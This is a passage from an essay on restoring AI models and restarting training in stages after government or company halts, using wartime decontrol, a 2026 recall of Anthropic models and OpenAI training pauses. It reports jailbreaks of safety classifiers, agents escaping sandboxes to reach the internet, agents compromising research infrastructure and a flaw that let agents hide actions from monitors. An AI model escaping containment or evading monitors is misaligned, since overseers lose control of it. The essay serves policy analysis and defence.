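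The US price control law expired at the end of June 1946, after Truman vetoed an extension he considered too weak. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index had risen by less than 3% in the first half of the year, but it rose by about 6% between June and July. Congress revived the controls on 25 July with many exemptions. When price ceilings returned for meat, farmers held back their cattle and shops ran short of meat. Truman freed meat prices in October and nearly all others in November. The index ended the year 18% higher than it began.

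Part of the July jump was earlier inflation becoming visible, since sellers had been evading the ceilings by using black markets and selling poorer goods. But the episode suggests that a restored control can be weaker than the original, because farmers who had just seen the ceilings disappear could reasonably hope they would disappear again.

*Resource Management* (Reed, Dickson and Hodge, 1984), a study for the US emergency management agency, found that managers often had the most difficulty moving from light controls to complete ones. The study covered mobilisation for war, but a regulator that had lifted nearly all AI restrictions and then needed to reimpose them all would face the same transition.

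Britain removed its controls much more slowly and did not end food rationing until July 1954. It even rationed bread from 1946 to 1948, which it had never done during the war. Even at this pace, the government misjudged demand when it stopped rationing sweets in April 1949. Demand far exceeded supply, and the government brought rationing back in August for another three and a half years, though the mistake affected only sweets. Britain was also short of the dollars it needed to buy food abroad, so comparing the two countries is not a clean test of fast and slow release.

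### How much the controls achieved

Landon-Lane and Rockoff think that the Controlled Materials Plan came too late to explain the great rise in American arms production, although many histories credit the plan with it. Monthly munitions output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak when the plan became compulsory. In their statistical tests, the growth of most types of munitions sped up in January 1942, just after Pearl Harbor, and slowed in late 1943 or 1944. Ammunition was the only category whose growth sped up again in between, and that happened in February 1943, before even the plan's trial period began.

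The metals were also becoming less scarce. Copper production peaked in June 1943 and aluminium production in October, because orders fell. In the third quarter of 1943, agencies passed on only 93% of the carbon steel they had been given, which suggests the ration tickets were not very valuable. Landon-Lane and Rockoff explain the growth in output more simply, arguing that new factories took time to build and that firms rushed into war work for the profits, much as prospectors rushed to California in 1849.

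Their argument is about whether the plan raised output. It does not show that limitation orders had no effect, since they plainly stopped car production. But it does affect how to interpret 1945, because if the metal controls were no longer holding much back, their smooth removal is weak evidence that a regulator can safely lift a control quickly. The limits on building and prices were still holding back strong demand, and ending them did cause trouble. Before lifting an AI restriction, a regulator should therefore find out what developers would do as soon as it ended. A regulator could lift a compute cap with few formalities if the cap is well above what anyone plans to use.

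### What carries over to AI

Chips are the closest match to steel, since an authority could count them and allot them to approved purposes. The authority would probably receive inflated requests, as the board did. Chips would also require more supervision than steel, because a data centre can train a permitted model one week and a forbidden one the next, while steel that had been made into a tank could not easily be used for anything else. Inspectors would have to monitor how the chips were used as well as where they went.

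Models are much less like wartime goods, because people can copy them. In 1946 the government could stop a hotel that nobody had started building, but a government could not stop the use of a model whose weights were already public. The exemption for building projects already under way would also be a bad precedent. A half-built hotel was harmless apart from the materials it used, whereas an unfinished training run could be what caused the emergency.

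The controls also differ in purpose. Wartime controls diverted scarce goods to the military, and they lost most of their justification on a day that everyone could identify. AI restrictions respond to a hazard that may still exist after public alarm has faded and the emergency powers have expired. The rapid release of August 1945 is therefore a poor model. Spot authorization is a better one, because officials ran it while the war continued and could tighten it when conditions worsened. The comparison is still limited, because a mistaken permit in 1944 took a little labour from the war effort for a few weeks, while a mistake about a frontier model could be permanent.

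Wartime manufacturers also had financial reasons to cooperate. War spending made up 40% of US national output in 1944, according to Gropman, and Rockoff notes that contracts covering a firm's costs plus a profit removed most of the risk of converting a factory. AI developers depend much more on private customers and investors, so in a halt they would lose income that no government contract replaces. They therefore have more reason to press for an early restart or challenge the restriction in court. A government could reduce this pressure by paying them for safety research or defensive work during the halt.

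Rockoff asked whether the wartime economy could serve as a model for dealing with climate change. He was encouraged by how quickly industry had adapted, but thought the war's unusual political consensus limited the model's usefulness. The same caution applies to AI, where people disagree about whether there is an emergency at all. Disputes between competitors would probably be similar, though, with a developer still under restriction objecting to a rival's head start as some manufacturers did in 1944.

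### An illustrative order for AI

Suppose a government has halted frontier training and withdrawn the newest models after an incident. It might release them in this order:

| Step | What may resume | Form of permission | Test before the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safety research on existing models, security repairs and experiments below a low compute limit | General permission, with reporting | Inspectors can confirm how much compute each developer uses |
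| 2 | Defensive uses by vetted organisations, such as finding flaws in their own software | Approval of each organisation | Developers can detect misuse and cut off a user quickly |
| 3 | Public access to hosted models | Approval of each model version | Safeguards withstand a set amount of expert attack |
| 4 | Medium-sized training runs, and reinforcement learning in sealed environments | A licence for each run | Containment holds when strong models try to escape |
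| 5 | The largest training runs | A licence for each run, with stops for testing | |

The table starts with work that needs few resources and is easy to reverse, and each step produces some of the evidence officials need for the next. OpenAI likewise chose to put safety work first in 2026. As in 1944, developers could prepare for a later step before they had permission to take it, for example by writing code or building test environments. Publishing weights is not in the table because nobody can undo it, so it would need a separate decision even after step 5.

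The wartime priority ratings suggest that if safety research can restart first, developers will describe more of their work as safety research, and officials will find it hard to refuse them. Sometimes the description will be fair, since training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and more useful, and therefore more profitable. A low compute limit in the first step would limit the harm from overly generous labelling, but it would also exclude some valuable safety work on the largest models.

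Defensive uses have a similar problem, since a model that finds flaws in an organisation's own software can find them in other people's. Vetting users reduces this danger but favours large, established organisations. In 1944 the typical applicant was a workshop with fewer than 50 employees. An AI regulator that wanted small firms to apply would have to make its applications simple enough for them to complete.

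Leaving the largest training runs until last may also make them more dangerous. Chips and better algorithms would accumulate during the halt, as Gan's model of a pause assumes for computing power, so the first big run afterwards might produce a larger jump in capability than any before it. Raising the compute cap in small steps would reduce the jump, but it would prolong the restriction and every extra step would need reviewers.

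An alternative to the sequence is to lift all the restrictions at once and monitor closely. This would require far fewer decisions and give officials less opportunity to favour particular companies, and it worked for most of American industry in 1945. It seems reasonable for work that poses little danger or that a developer can stop immediately. The case is much weaker for the largest training runs, because monitoring might detect a disaster only after it had become irreversible.

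The table also assumes that a larger training run is more dangerous than public access to an existing model. If criminals had caused the emergency by misusing a released model, the opposite might be true for a time, because restoring public access would give them that model back, while they could not use one in a sealed training run. In that case, officials should allow some of the training in steps 4 and 5 before the public access in step 3.

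## Restoring access to a suspended model

There has been one real trial of restoring access to vetted organisations before the public. In June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, then allowed them back over five days, the clearest case so far of a government lifting a restriction on a released AI model in stages. The more dangerous version came back first because officials could choose who used it.

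### Two versions of one model

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. The models share the same weights but have different safeguards. Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers that passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos 5 did not have this restriction for cybersecurity. It went to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that defend important software. In *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Wingrove and Metz (2026) put the membership at about 200 firms.

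Before the launch, outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. US officials had also tested the model. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying that the government approved its release.

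Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, then found a way to make Fable 5 identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon told the administration, and on 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic the export-control letter. Unable to check nationality, the company withdrew both models for everyone. According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Lutnick when he realised the letter would have this effect, and Lutnick told him that this was the goal. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that the ban also covered security teams in allied countries.

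| Date in 2026 | Who could use Mythos 5 | Who could use Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Glasswing members | Everyone |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | Over 100 US institutions cleared for access | No customers |
| 30 June | Controls end, but access stays limited | Controls end |
| 1 July | A set of US organisations | Everyone |

### What the government feared and what Anthropic found

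The stated concern in Lutnick's letter was that foreign military intelligence services might obtain the models. Officials were also worried about who had access to Mythos 5, an issue unrelated to Amazon's finding. Washington Examiner's *Anthropic meeting with White House to resolve Mythos and Fable AI restrictions* reports suspicions that a group linked to China had gained access to it. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) adds that the US thought some of the model's users were too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Improving Fable 5's classifiers would not address concerns about Mythos 5's customers.

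Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed it (S&P Global, 2026).

Anthropic tested whether weaker models could do what Amazon's researchers had seen. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small model Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. More than 80 security executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

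This is good evidence that the demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the gap was harmless, because Fable 5 has abilities that those other models lack. Officials could reasonably ask whether the same technique would unlock them. Anthropic answered that the technique had exposed only routine defensive work, which the classifiers blocked as a precaution. The company ran these comparisons itself, but a government laboratory with the Amazon report could repeat them in days. Doing so before a recall would show whether withdrawing the model would deprive attackers of anything.

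### What changed before the models returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to the official quoted by Axios, the company wanted to prove that it had solved the problem, but CAISI and the National Security Agency judged its changes inadequate. Anthropic made further fixes, and the heads of the agencies gradually approved them.

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic said that in the remaining cases the answers might lack the detail an attacker would need. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is little evidence of how the safeguards would handle a different one. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

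CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards before and after the change. According to Anthropic, they agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". That is hard to reconcile with the official's account that CAISI found the first fixes inadequate. Perhaps the testers thought the safeguards were strong overall but still wanted this gap closed. Anthropic published no scores from the tests, so outsiders cannot tell.

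Lutnick's letter ending the controls also recorded Anthropic's promises on security risks, future releases and malicious activity. Spencer Fane notes that the specific terms of those commitments remain undisclosed. Anthropic offered more in its own announcement: early access for officials to new models and their safeguards, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for joint research. The company also began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon and other companies.

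### Which change secured the release

The classifier protects Fable 5, so it cannot explain why Mythos 5 returned on 26 June. Mythos 5 came back with its cybersecurity abilities available, but the list of users had changed. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the exemption covered only customers named in an annex to the letter and their foreign employees. Lutnick wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place but did not say what they were.

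The classifier is the most likely reason Fable 5 was released. According to the official, the agencies rejected one set of fixes and accepted another, which suggests that the release depended on technical work. The promises probably mattered too, since Lutnick put them in the letter and reserved the right to restore the licence requirement if Anthropic broke them. But they concern future conduct, so officials could not have checked by 30 June whether the company would keep them. Lutnick also relied on an evaluation of the diversion risks "now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Without seeing that evaluation, nobody outside the talks can say how much each change mattered. Pressure from customers, allies and the security experts may also have helped.

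Anthropic did not know the conditions in advance. Lutnick's first letter explained how to apply for a licence and kept the requirement in force "until further notice", according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Officials told the company that they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns, but this gave it no test to meet. Even after the partial clearance, Wingrove and Metz found it unclear what steps had satisfied the officials. Anthropic achieved the 99% figure, but no official had published it as a pass mark. The government's reported approval before launch had protected the model for only three days.

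Not all earlier users of Mythos 5 regained access when the controls legally ended. From 30 June Anthropic needed no licence to offer the model abroad, but it was still coordinating with the government over which partners could return. In September the successor, Mythos 5.1, was available only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026). Anthropic had always planned to limit this version, so the limits were partly its own choice. Still, anyone judging when the restriction ended should consider who could use the model as well as when the controls legally ended.

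### The cost of over-blocking

A developer that does not know what standard it must meet has a reason to block too much. Anthropic's classifiers already included what it calls a safety margin, meaning they block some requests that are probably harmless in case one is harmful. Widening the margin catches more attacks, but the number of harmless requests blocked rises steeply because harmful requests are rare.

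Suppose a hypothetical model receives a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others would block 99 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. If catching 99.9% meant wrongly flagging 3%, the developer would block about 20,000 more harmless requests a day to stop roughly one more harmful one. That may be worthwhile if the request could contribute to a pandemic, but it makes little sense if the user can get the same answer from a competitor's model.

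Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company chose to launch Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked and narrow the block later, because waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model by weeks or months. To make the block less disruptive, Anthropic passed blocked requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. An update on 7 August cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about symptoms and laboratory results mostly reached Fable 5 after that, but professional work in virology and drug development still did not.

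Reducing cybersecurity interventions took longer. With Fable 5.1, released on 1 September, some users could expect roughly 60% fewer interventions per session, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then, some customers were already looking elsewhere. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. Anthropic's safeguards no longer apply to users who switch to a model with weaker ones.

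Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the new models reports that Fable 5.1 lets every user search source code for vulnerabilities. Most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do in June was find vulnerabilities. Less than 12 weeks after their result led to a worldwide withdrawal, Anthropic was offering everyone much the same ability in a more capable model. Either the June block was broader than the danger required, or the danger had fallen as other models gained the same skill. Either way, officials who accept a hurried safeguard as a condition of release should set a date to review it. They should also measure how many harmless requests it blocks, because a developer can do well on a test that counts only missed attacks by blocking everything.

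### The limited release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI's experience was milder. On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 returned, the company released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, roughly 20 according to Quartz (2026), because the government had asked it to. CAISI evaluated the model, OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington, and the administration approved a general release, which began on 9 July. Altman described a "collaborative back and forth" in which officials raised concerns and the company resolved them.

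OpenAI had already used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks, according to its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026). It used the preview partly to learn whether the safeguards interfered with legitimate work, which attack tests cannot show. Twenty selected partners are a poor sample of the public, but they can reveal the worst obstacles before millions of people meet them. The delay also took nothing away from existing customers, whereas companies that had started to build on Fable 5 lost it without notice. If officials have doubts, raising them before a launch is much less disruptive than raising them afterward.

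How the government chose the partners was more controversial. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* reports that OpenAI sent officials a list of customers and received feedback, but that its executives could not share details of how the White House decided. Altman said he did not object to extensive safety testing. "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," he wrote, as quoted by Reuters in *The Straits Times*. OpenAI argued that this kind of process keeps the best tools from security teams and foreign partners who need them.

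The government has one good reason to be involved, which is that its intelligence agencies may know of a customer's ties to a hostile state when the developer doesn't, as in the worry about the South Korean company. That justifies letting officials object to particular customers, but not letting them decide which of two ordinary competitors gets the better tool first. A fairer procedure would let the developer admit anyone who met published criteria and give officials a few days to object on stated security grounds. The Mythos 5 letter instead allowed Lutnick to change the list of approved organisations "at any time", so a hospital or power company could not safely rely on the model for its defences.

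### Two earlier returns

Italy offers a better example of how to state conditions. At the end of March 2023, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models and did not check users' ages. About two weeks later, it published its conditions for lifting the order. By 30 April, OpenAI had to explain how it used data, give people ways to correct or delete information and object to its use, change the legal basis it relied on, and ask users their age.

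OpenAI restored ChatGPT on 28 April, about four weeks after withdrawing it. Some demands had later deadlines. For example, the company had until the end of September to introduce a stronger system for checking ages. Letting OpenAI meet some demands after restoring the service probably shortened the suspension.

Anyone could check whether most of the items on the list were in place, but meeting them did not settle whether the training had been lawful. The authority continued its investigation and fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and the company said it would appeal. Privacy notices and age checks are also much easier to specify than resistance to jailbreaks. Even so, Commerce could have published a comparable list in June 2026, with conditions such as blocking the reported technique, withstanding expert attacks for a set number of hours and reporting serious misuse within a day.

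The robotaxi company Cruise, owned mostly by General Motors, is an example of how a staged return can fail. In October 2023 a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle, which hit her and dragged her about 20 feet as it pulled over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, citing the danger to the public and saying that the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise soon stopped operating driverless cars nationwide.

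Cruise planned to return in three stages. People would first drive the cars to update the company's maps, then sit behind the wheel while the software drove, and finally leave the cars to drive alone. Cruise started manual driving in Phoenix in April 2024 and supervised driving there the following month. Human-driven cars returned to parts of the San Francisco Bay Area that autumn. In December, before Cruise resumed any driverless service, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business, citing growing competition and the time and money the business would need.

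The stages were sensible because each produced evidence for the next while a person could still prevent an accident. But the early stages brought in almost no revenue while rivals kept operating, and Cruise's owner lost patience. AI developers are better placed because vetted customers pay for access and older models remain on sale, but a small developer whose only model was suspended might still run out of money. Regulators could reduce that risk by publishing the test for each stage and deciding quickly once a company claims to have passed it.

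### A ladder of access

These cases suggest a general sequence for restoring a hosted model. A developer can limit who uses the model or what they can do with it, and tightening one limit can partly make up for loosening the other. For example, it may be safe to give a few known users abilities that would not be safe to give the public.

| Rung | Who gets what | Check before opening it |
|---|---|---|
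| 1 | Repair staff and government testers get the full model | The developer logs every session and can cut off any user at once |
| 2 | Named operators of critical systems get direct access | The operators are who they claim to be, protect their accounts and answer for their staff |
| 3 | Businesses get finished results through a product | Testers cannot steer the product to other tasks |
| 4 | The public gets the model with broad blocks | The reported technique fails, and experts find no universal jailbreak in a set time |
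| 5 | Verified professionals get fewer blocks in their own field | The developer confirms their work and can spot misuse |
| 6 | The public gets narrower blocks | The new classifier stops harmful requests as well as the old one and flags fewer harmless ones |

The models went offline because Anthropic could not check the nationality of hundreds of millions of people. Vetting organisations on the second rung avoids this problem, since Anthropic knew its Glasswing members. The June order would still have required it to separate foreign from American staff inside each firm, but the second letter also covered approved organisations' foreign employees. A developer that agreed a list of approved organisations with officials before any emergency could maintain access for hospitals and power companies during a suspension.

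The third rung comes from Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). From August, business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their own code and suggest repairs, but could not send it instructions. A person must approve every repair before anyone can implement it. Anthropic considers this much less risky than direct access because a malicious user has little chance to redirect the model. The lower risk depends on the product staying within its task, so testers should try to make it do something else.

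Anthropic opened these rungs in a different order, restoring the public version of the model seven weeks before it put Mythos 5 into the scanning product. The order should depend on the danger that prompted the suspension. After a jailbreak, a developer can safely offer finished results before it restores public access. A suspension over faulty advice might call for the reverse, since the results themselves would be suspect. If the model had acted outside its instructions, vetting users would do little good, and even the second rung would require evidence about how the model behaves.

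Each phase also needs a deadline for officials to decide on the next one. Mythos 5 shows how easily a temporary list of approved users can outlast the order that created it. If officials had to renew the list every 30 days and explain which check the developer had not yet passed, excluded customers would at least know why they were still waiting.

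## Restarting training

Restarting training is riskier than restoring access to a hosted model, which a developer can limit to 100 customers and withdraw the same day. A training run can cause harm while it is under way and may produce a more capable model than anyone has tested. Most of the practical evidence comes from OpenAI, which stopped and restarted parts of its training twice between July and October 2026. The company imposed both halts on itself, set its own conditions and wrote most of the published accounts, so the evidence is more useful for engineering a restart than for understanding how a regulator would oversee one.

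### The July halt

The first halt followed the Hugging Face break-in. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had also compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a shared service used for training. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the service returned with much tighter restrictions, and that RL compute dropped sharply while teams adapted their work.

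OpenAI also paused RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It reviewed the other stopped workloads one at a time. Some could resume under the new controls, while others needed changes first. Safety and alignment research moved to the new, more secure environments before other work. OpenAI stressed that it had not paused all research, training or customer products.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
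|---|---|
| 20 July | OpenAI shuts down a shared training service |
| Late July to early August | RL on the latest models intended for release stops for two weeks |
| 7 August | Work on Astra moves under stricter controls |
| 28 August | The largest RL run restarts |
| 20 September | An agent reaches the live internet, and OpenAI stops that run |
| 25 September | News of a wider halt emerges |
| 1 October | RL and internal use of frontier models resume |

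The requirements for restarting covered containment, monitoring and alignment. Code written by a model had to run in stronger isolation, so that a single breach would not be enough to reach the internet or other internal networks. Automated monitors had to cover all RL and all tool-using tests for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If a monitor reports a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company also began to require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but did not publish a pass mark.

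OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute used for the model activity it covers. The overhead on a whole training run would be smaller, since part of the compute goes into adjusting the weights. A growing company could bear even the full 20%. If a developer's compute doubled every six months, as in Gan's model of a pause, the developer would make up the loss in about seven weeks.

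The largest run restarted on 28 August, while OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. A regulator approving runs from smallest to largest would have cleared those smaller runs first. OpenAI's order seems to have depended more on which environments were ready, although it had used smaller runs to test its safeguards before restarting the largest. For a hazard like this one, the security of the environment may be a better guide to the order of restarts than the size of the run.

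### The September halt

The new safeguards failed 23 days after that restart. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached the live internet, which OpenAI had meant to prevent. (Some news reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, misprint the date as 2 September.) Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reported that the upgrades made after July were insufficient.

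OpenAI stopped the run and later halted all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), it would restart only after confirming that it had closed the gap and doing further adversarial testing of the whole system. These conditions were more specific than its statement, quoted by Boston 25 News, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". It also said it expected to pause again in future.

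*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* reports that OpenAI decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident, even though the training had correctly penalised the agent's behaviour. That seems prudent, because a penalty for one escape does not show what else the model has learned.

To meet the second condition, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws and escaped, and OpenAI made repairs before it resumed training on 1 October. ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* counts the 11 days from the incident. If the wider halt began when the news emerged on 25 September, it lasted six days.

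This was a more demanding test than checking one repair, because it meant looking for weaknesses that nobody had reported. OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, so harder routes may remain. But frontier training was now cut off from the internet, so the restart did not depend only on finding every flaw.

Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security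 overhaul* (2026). Since monitoring was one of the requirements for restarting, a regulator would want the people who found a flaw to retest it before training resumed.

On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, announced that the company had postponed pre-training of its next flagship model from November to January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that the delay will last at least six weeks, that no incident prompted it, and that Anthropic will extend it if security work has not progressed enough. Unlike an emergency halt, a planned delay lets a company move staff and reserve hardware in advance. Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) adds that Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable successors, and that Amodei suggested a legal waiting period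 of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic is continuing smaller research during the delay, which Amodei acknowledged will recover some of the lost time. OpenAI's records roughly indicate how much time a developer can recover this way.

### Where the restricted compute went

On 7 August OpenAI restricted Astra to more secure research environments because early tests suggested that the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the next week, the number of graphics processors (GPUs) allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the number for other classes rose by 17.2%. OpenAI says the rise offset about 85% of the fall. It did not publish the GPU counts, but their proportions can be calculated from these percentages.

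Let *A* be the Astra-class allocation before the restriction and *B* the allocation to everything else. The rise in *B* equals 85% of the fall in *A*:

0.172 × *B* = 0.85 × 0.592 × *A*, so *B* ≈ 2.9 × *A*

Setting the original Astra-class allocation at 100 gives these amounts:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra-class models | 100 | 41 | −59.2% |
| Other classes | 293 | 343 | +17.2% |
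| Total | 393 | 384 | −2.3% |

The other classes were about three times as large as the restricted one, so a modest increase in their share absorbed most of the freed compute. Even if none of that compute had shifted to them, the restriction would have reduced the total by only about 15%.

These figures cover one week and only the RL workloads that OpenAI analysed. Other classes might have grown anyway, because teams were still recovering from the July shutdown. That shutdown had already reduced work on Astra, so the model's normal share was probably larger. OpenAI says only that the pattern is consistent with substitution, though it adds that researchers described moving compute they could no longer use for Astra to other work.

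The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* treats the figures as a measure of what a restriction achieves inside a company that wanted it to work. That criticism is fair if the aim is to slow AI progress. But OpenAI restricted Astra to keep a model with dangerous hacking skills in secure environments, and it can do that while moving other work to weaker models. A GPU hour spent on an older model may also advance the frontier less than one spent on Astra, though researchers may discover methods they can later apply to Astra.

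A narrow restriction can therefore contain one model without slowing its developer much. The July shutdown had a much larger effect on total RL compute because many projects depended on the same service. To slow development generally, a regulator would need to limit all of a developer's frontier research, or at least every model above a stated level of capability. Limiting only the largest runs would leave developers a lot of room to substitute other work, since Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments.

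A regulator could also decide where the freed compute should go. It might allow a developer to use the restricted share for testing safeguards, and require weekly figures on compute use for every class of model, so that it could see a rise in one class even if use in another fell.

### Raising a compute cap in steps

A compute cap applies to every model, so a developer cannot avoid it by moving work to another class of model. A regulator could end a halt gradually by setting a low cap, letting developers train up to it, testing the resulting models and then raising the cap.

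The regulator first has to choose whether to limit the total operations in a training run or the speed of a cluster of chips. Al Ramiah and colleagues note that regulatory proposals often cite 10²⁵ FLOP for a run or 10²⁰ operations per second for a cluster. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would reach 10²⁵ operations in 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours. A limit on speed is easier to inspect, because inspectors can count chips, but it doesn't restrict how long a run can last. A limit on total operations requires reliable records of each run.

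The rules must also define which operations count as part of a run. Epoch AI points out that a developer might use a larger model to generate training data for a smaller one. If the compute used to generate that data does not count, developers can shift compute to data generation and stay under the cap. Epoch AI also estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 used less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5, so a newer model does not always need more.

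Suppose a regulator wants to raise a cap from 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP and allows six months at each step for training and testing.

| Each step multiplies the cap by | Steps needed | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 1 year |
| About 3.2 | 4 | 2 years |
| 2 | 7 | 3.5 years |

Raising the cap in smaller steps limits each jump in capability, but doubling it each time would take more than three times as long as multiplying it by ten. Large steps would make sense while the cap is well below the biggest runs from before the halt, and smaller ones after that. Even the early runs would not be entirely familiar, because developers would be using better algorithms than before.

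### How a fixed cap loosens

Those better algorithms also loosen a fixed compute cap. If efficiency triples each year, the low end of Barnett's range, then after *t* years the cap permits 3ᵗ times as much effective compute as it did at the start. Effective compute here means the amount needed to get the same results with the algorithms available when the cap began.

| Years since the cap began | Effective compute under an unchanged cap | Cap needed to hold effective compute steady |
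|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 times the original | 10²⁵ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 times | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 times | 1.1 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 27 times | 3.7 × 10²³ |

A regulator that doubled the cap every six months would also loosen it more than intended. Efficiency would rise by a factor of about 1.7 in each six months, so the effective limit would rise by a factor of about 3.5. To let the effective limit only double, the regulator would raise the cap by about 15%. If efficiency improved fourfold a year, the effective limit would double every six months with no change to the cap.

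Nobody knows in advance how quickly the compute needed to reach a given capability will fall. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest measuring this with a broad set of capability tests. When a new model reaches an established score with less compute than the previous best, the regulator would lower the compute threshold. They also want a substantial safety margin because the tests are imprecise. The method gives developers a reason to conceal improvements, since disclosing one could lower the threshold for everyone. The regulator would therefore need access to training records as well as test scores.

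Adjusting quickly also requires legal authority. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission update its compute threshold without Parliament's full approval, and a regulator managing a restart would probably need a similar power.

Lowering a cap brings smaller developers under the rules. The draft treaty estimates that 16 H100 chips can perform 10²² operations in a week, so a run of 10²⁵ would take about 16,000 chips in the same period. At the two-year figure in the table, about 1,800 chips would be enough, and inspectors would have many more sites to check. Existing abilities would also keep spreading. In a review of 2025, Epoch AI found that the best open models able to run on a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the frontier. Smaller models may therefore catch up with the frontier even if a cap freezes it.

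### Hardware that enforces the limit

An authority could have limits built into the chips instead of relying on records. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe several ways to do this. A chip with a FLOP cap would stop after a set number of operations. Under offline licensing, a chip would work only while it had a valid licence, which its owner could renew without connecting the chip to the internet. A fixed-set design would let a chip exchange data at high speed only with a chosen group of other chips, so owners could not join many small clusters into a large one.

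Licences would suit a gradual restart best. The authority could loosen the limit by issuing larger licences, and chips would stop working if it issued none. That default would be useful if officials feared an unauthorised restart, but an administrative delay could also shut down harmless services. With fixed sets, loosening the limit might take longer if technicians had to reconnect the hardware.

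These mechanisms can measure how much a chip computes more easily than what the computation is for. At the rate in the draft treaty, an H100 performs about 6 × 10²⁰ operations in a week, whether it is training a frontier model or answering questions for a hospital. An equal allowance for every chip would limit all uses of AI, while a developer with enough chips could still complete a very large run. A fixed set of 1,000 chips would slow such a run but could still reach 10²⁵ operations in about 16 weeks. An authority would need to combine hardware limits with inspections of what the chips are doing.

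Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that not all of the hardware modifications are ready to use. An authority would also have to modify, replace or separately monitor the chips already in data centres. Hardware enforcement is therefore more realistic for a long restriction than for a halt of a few weeks.

### Stopping and resuming together

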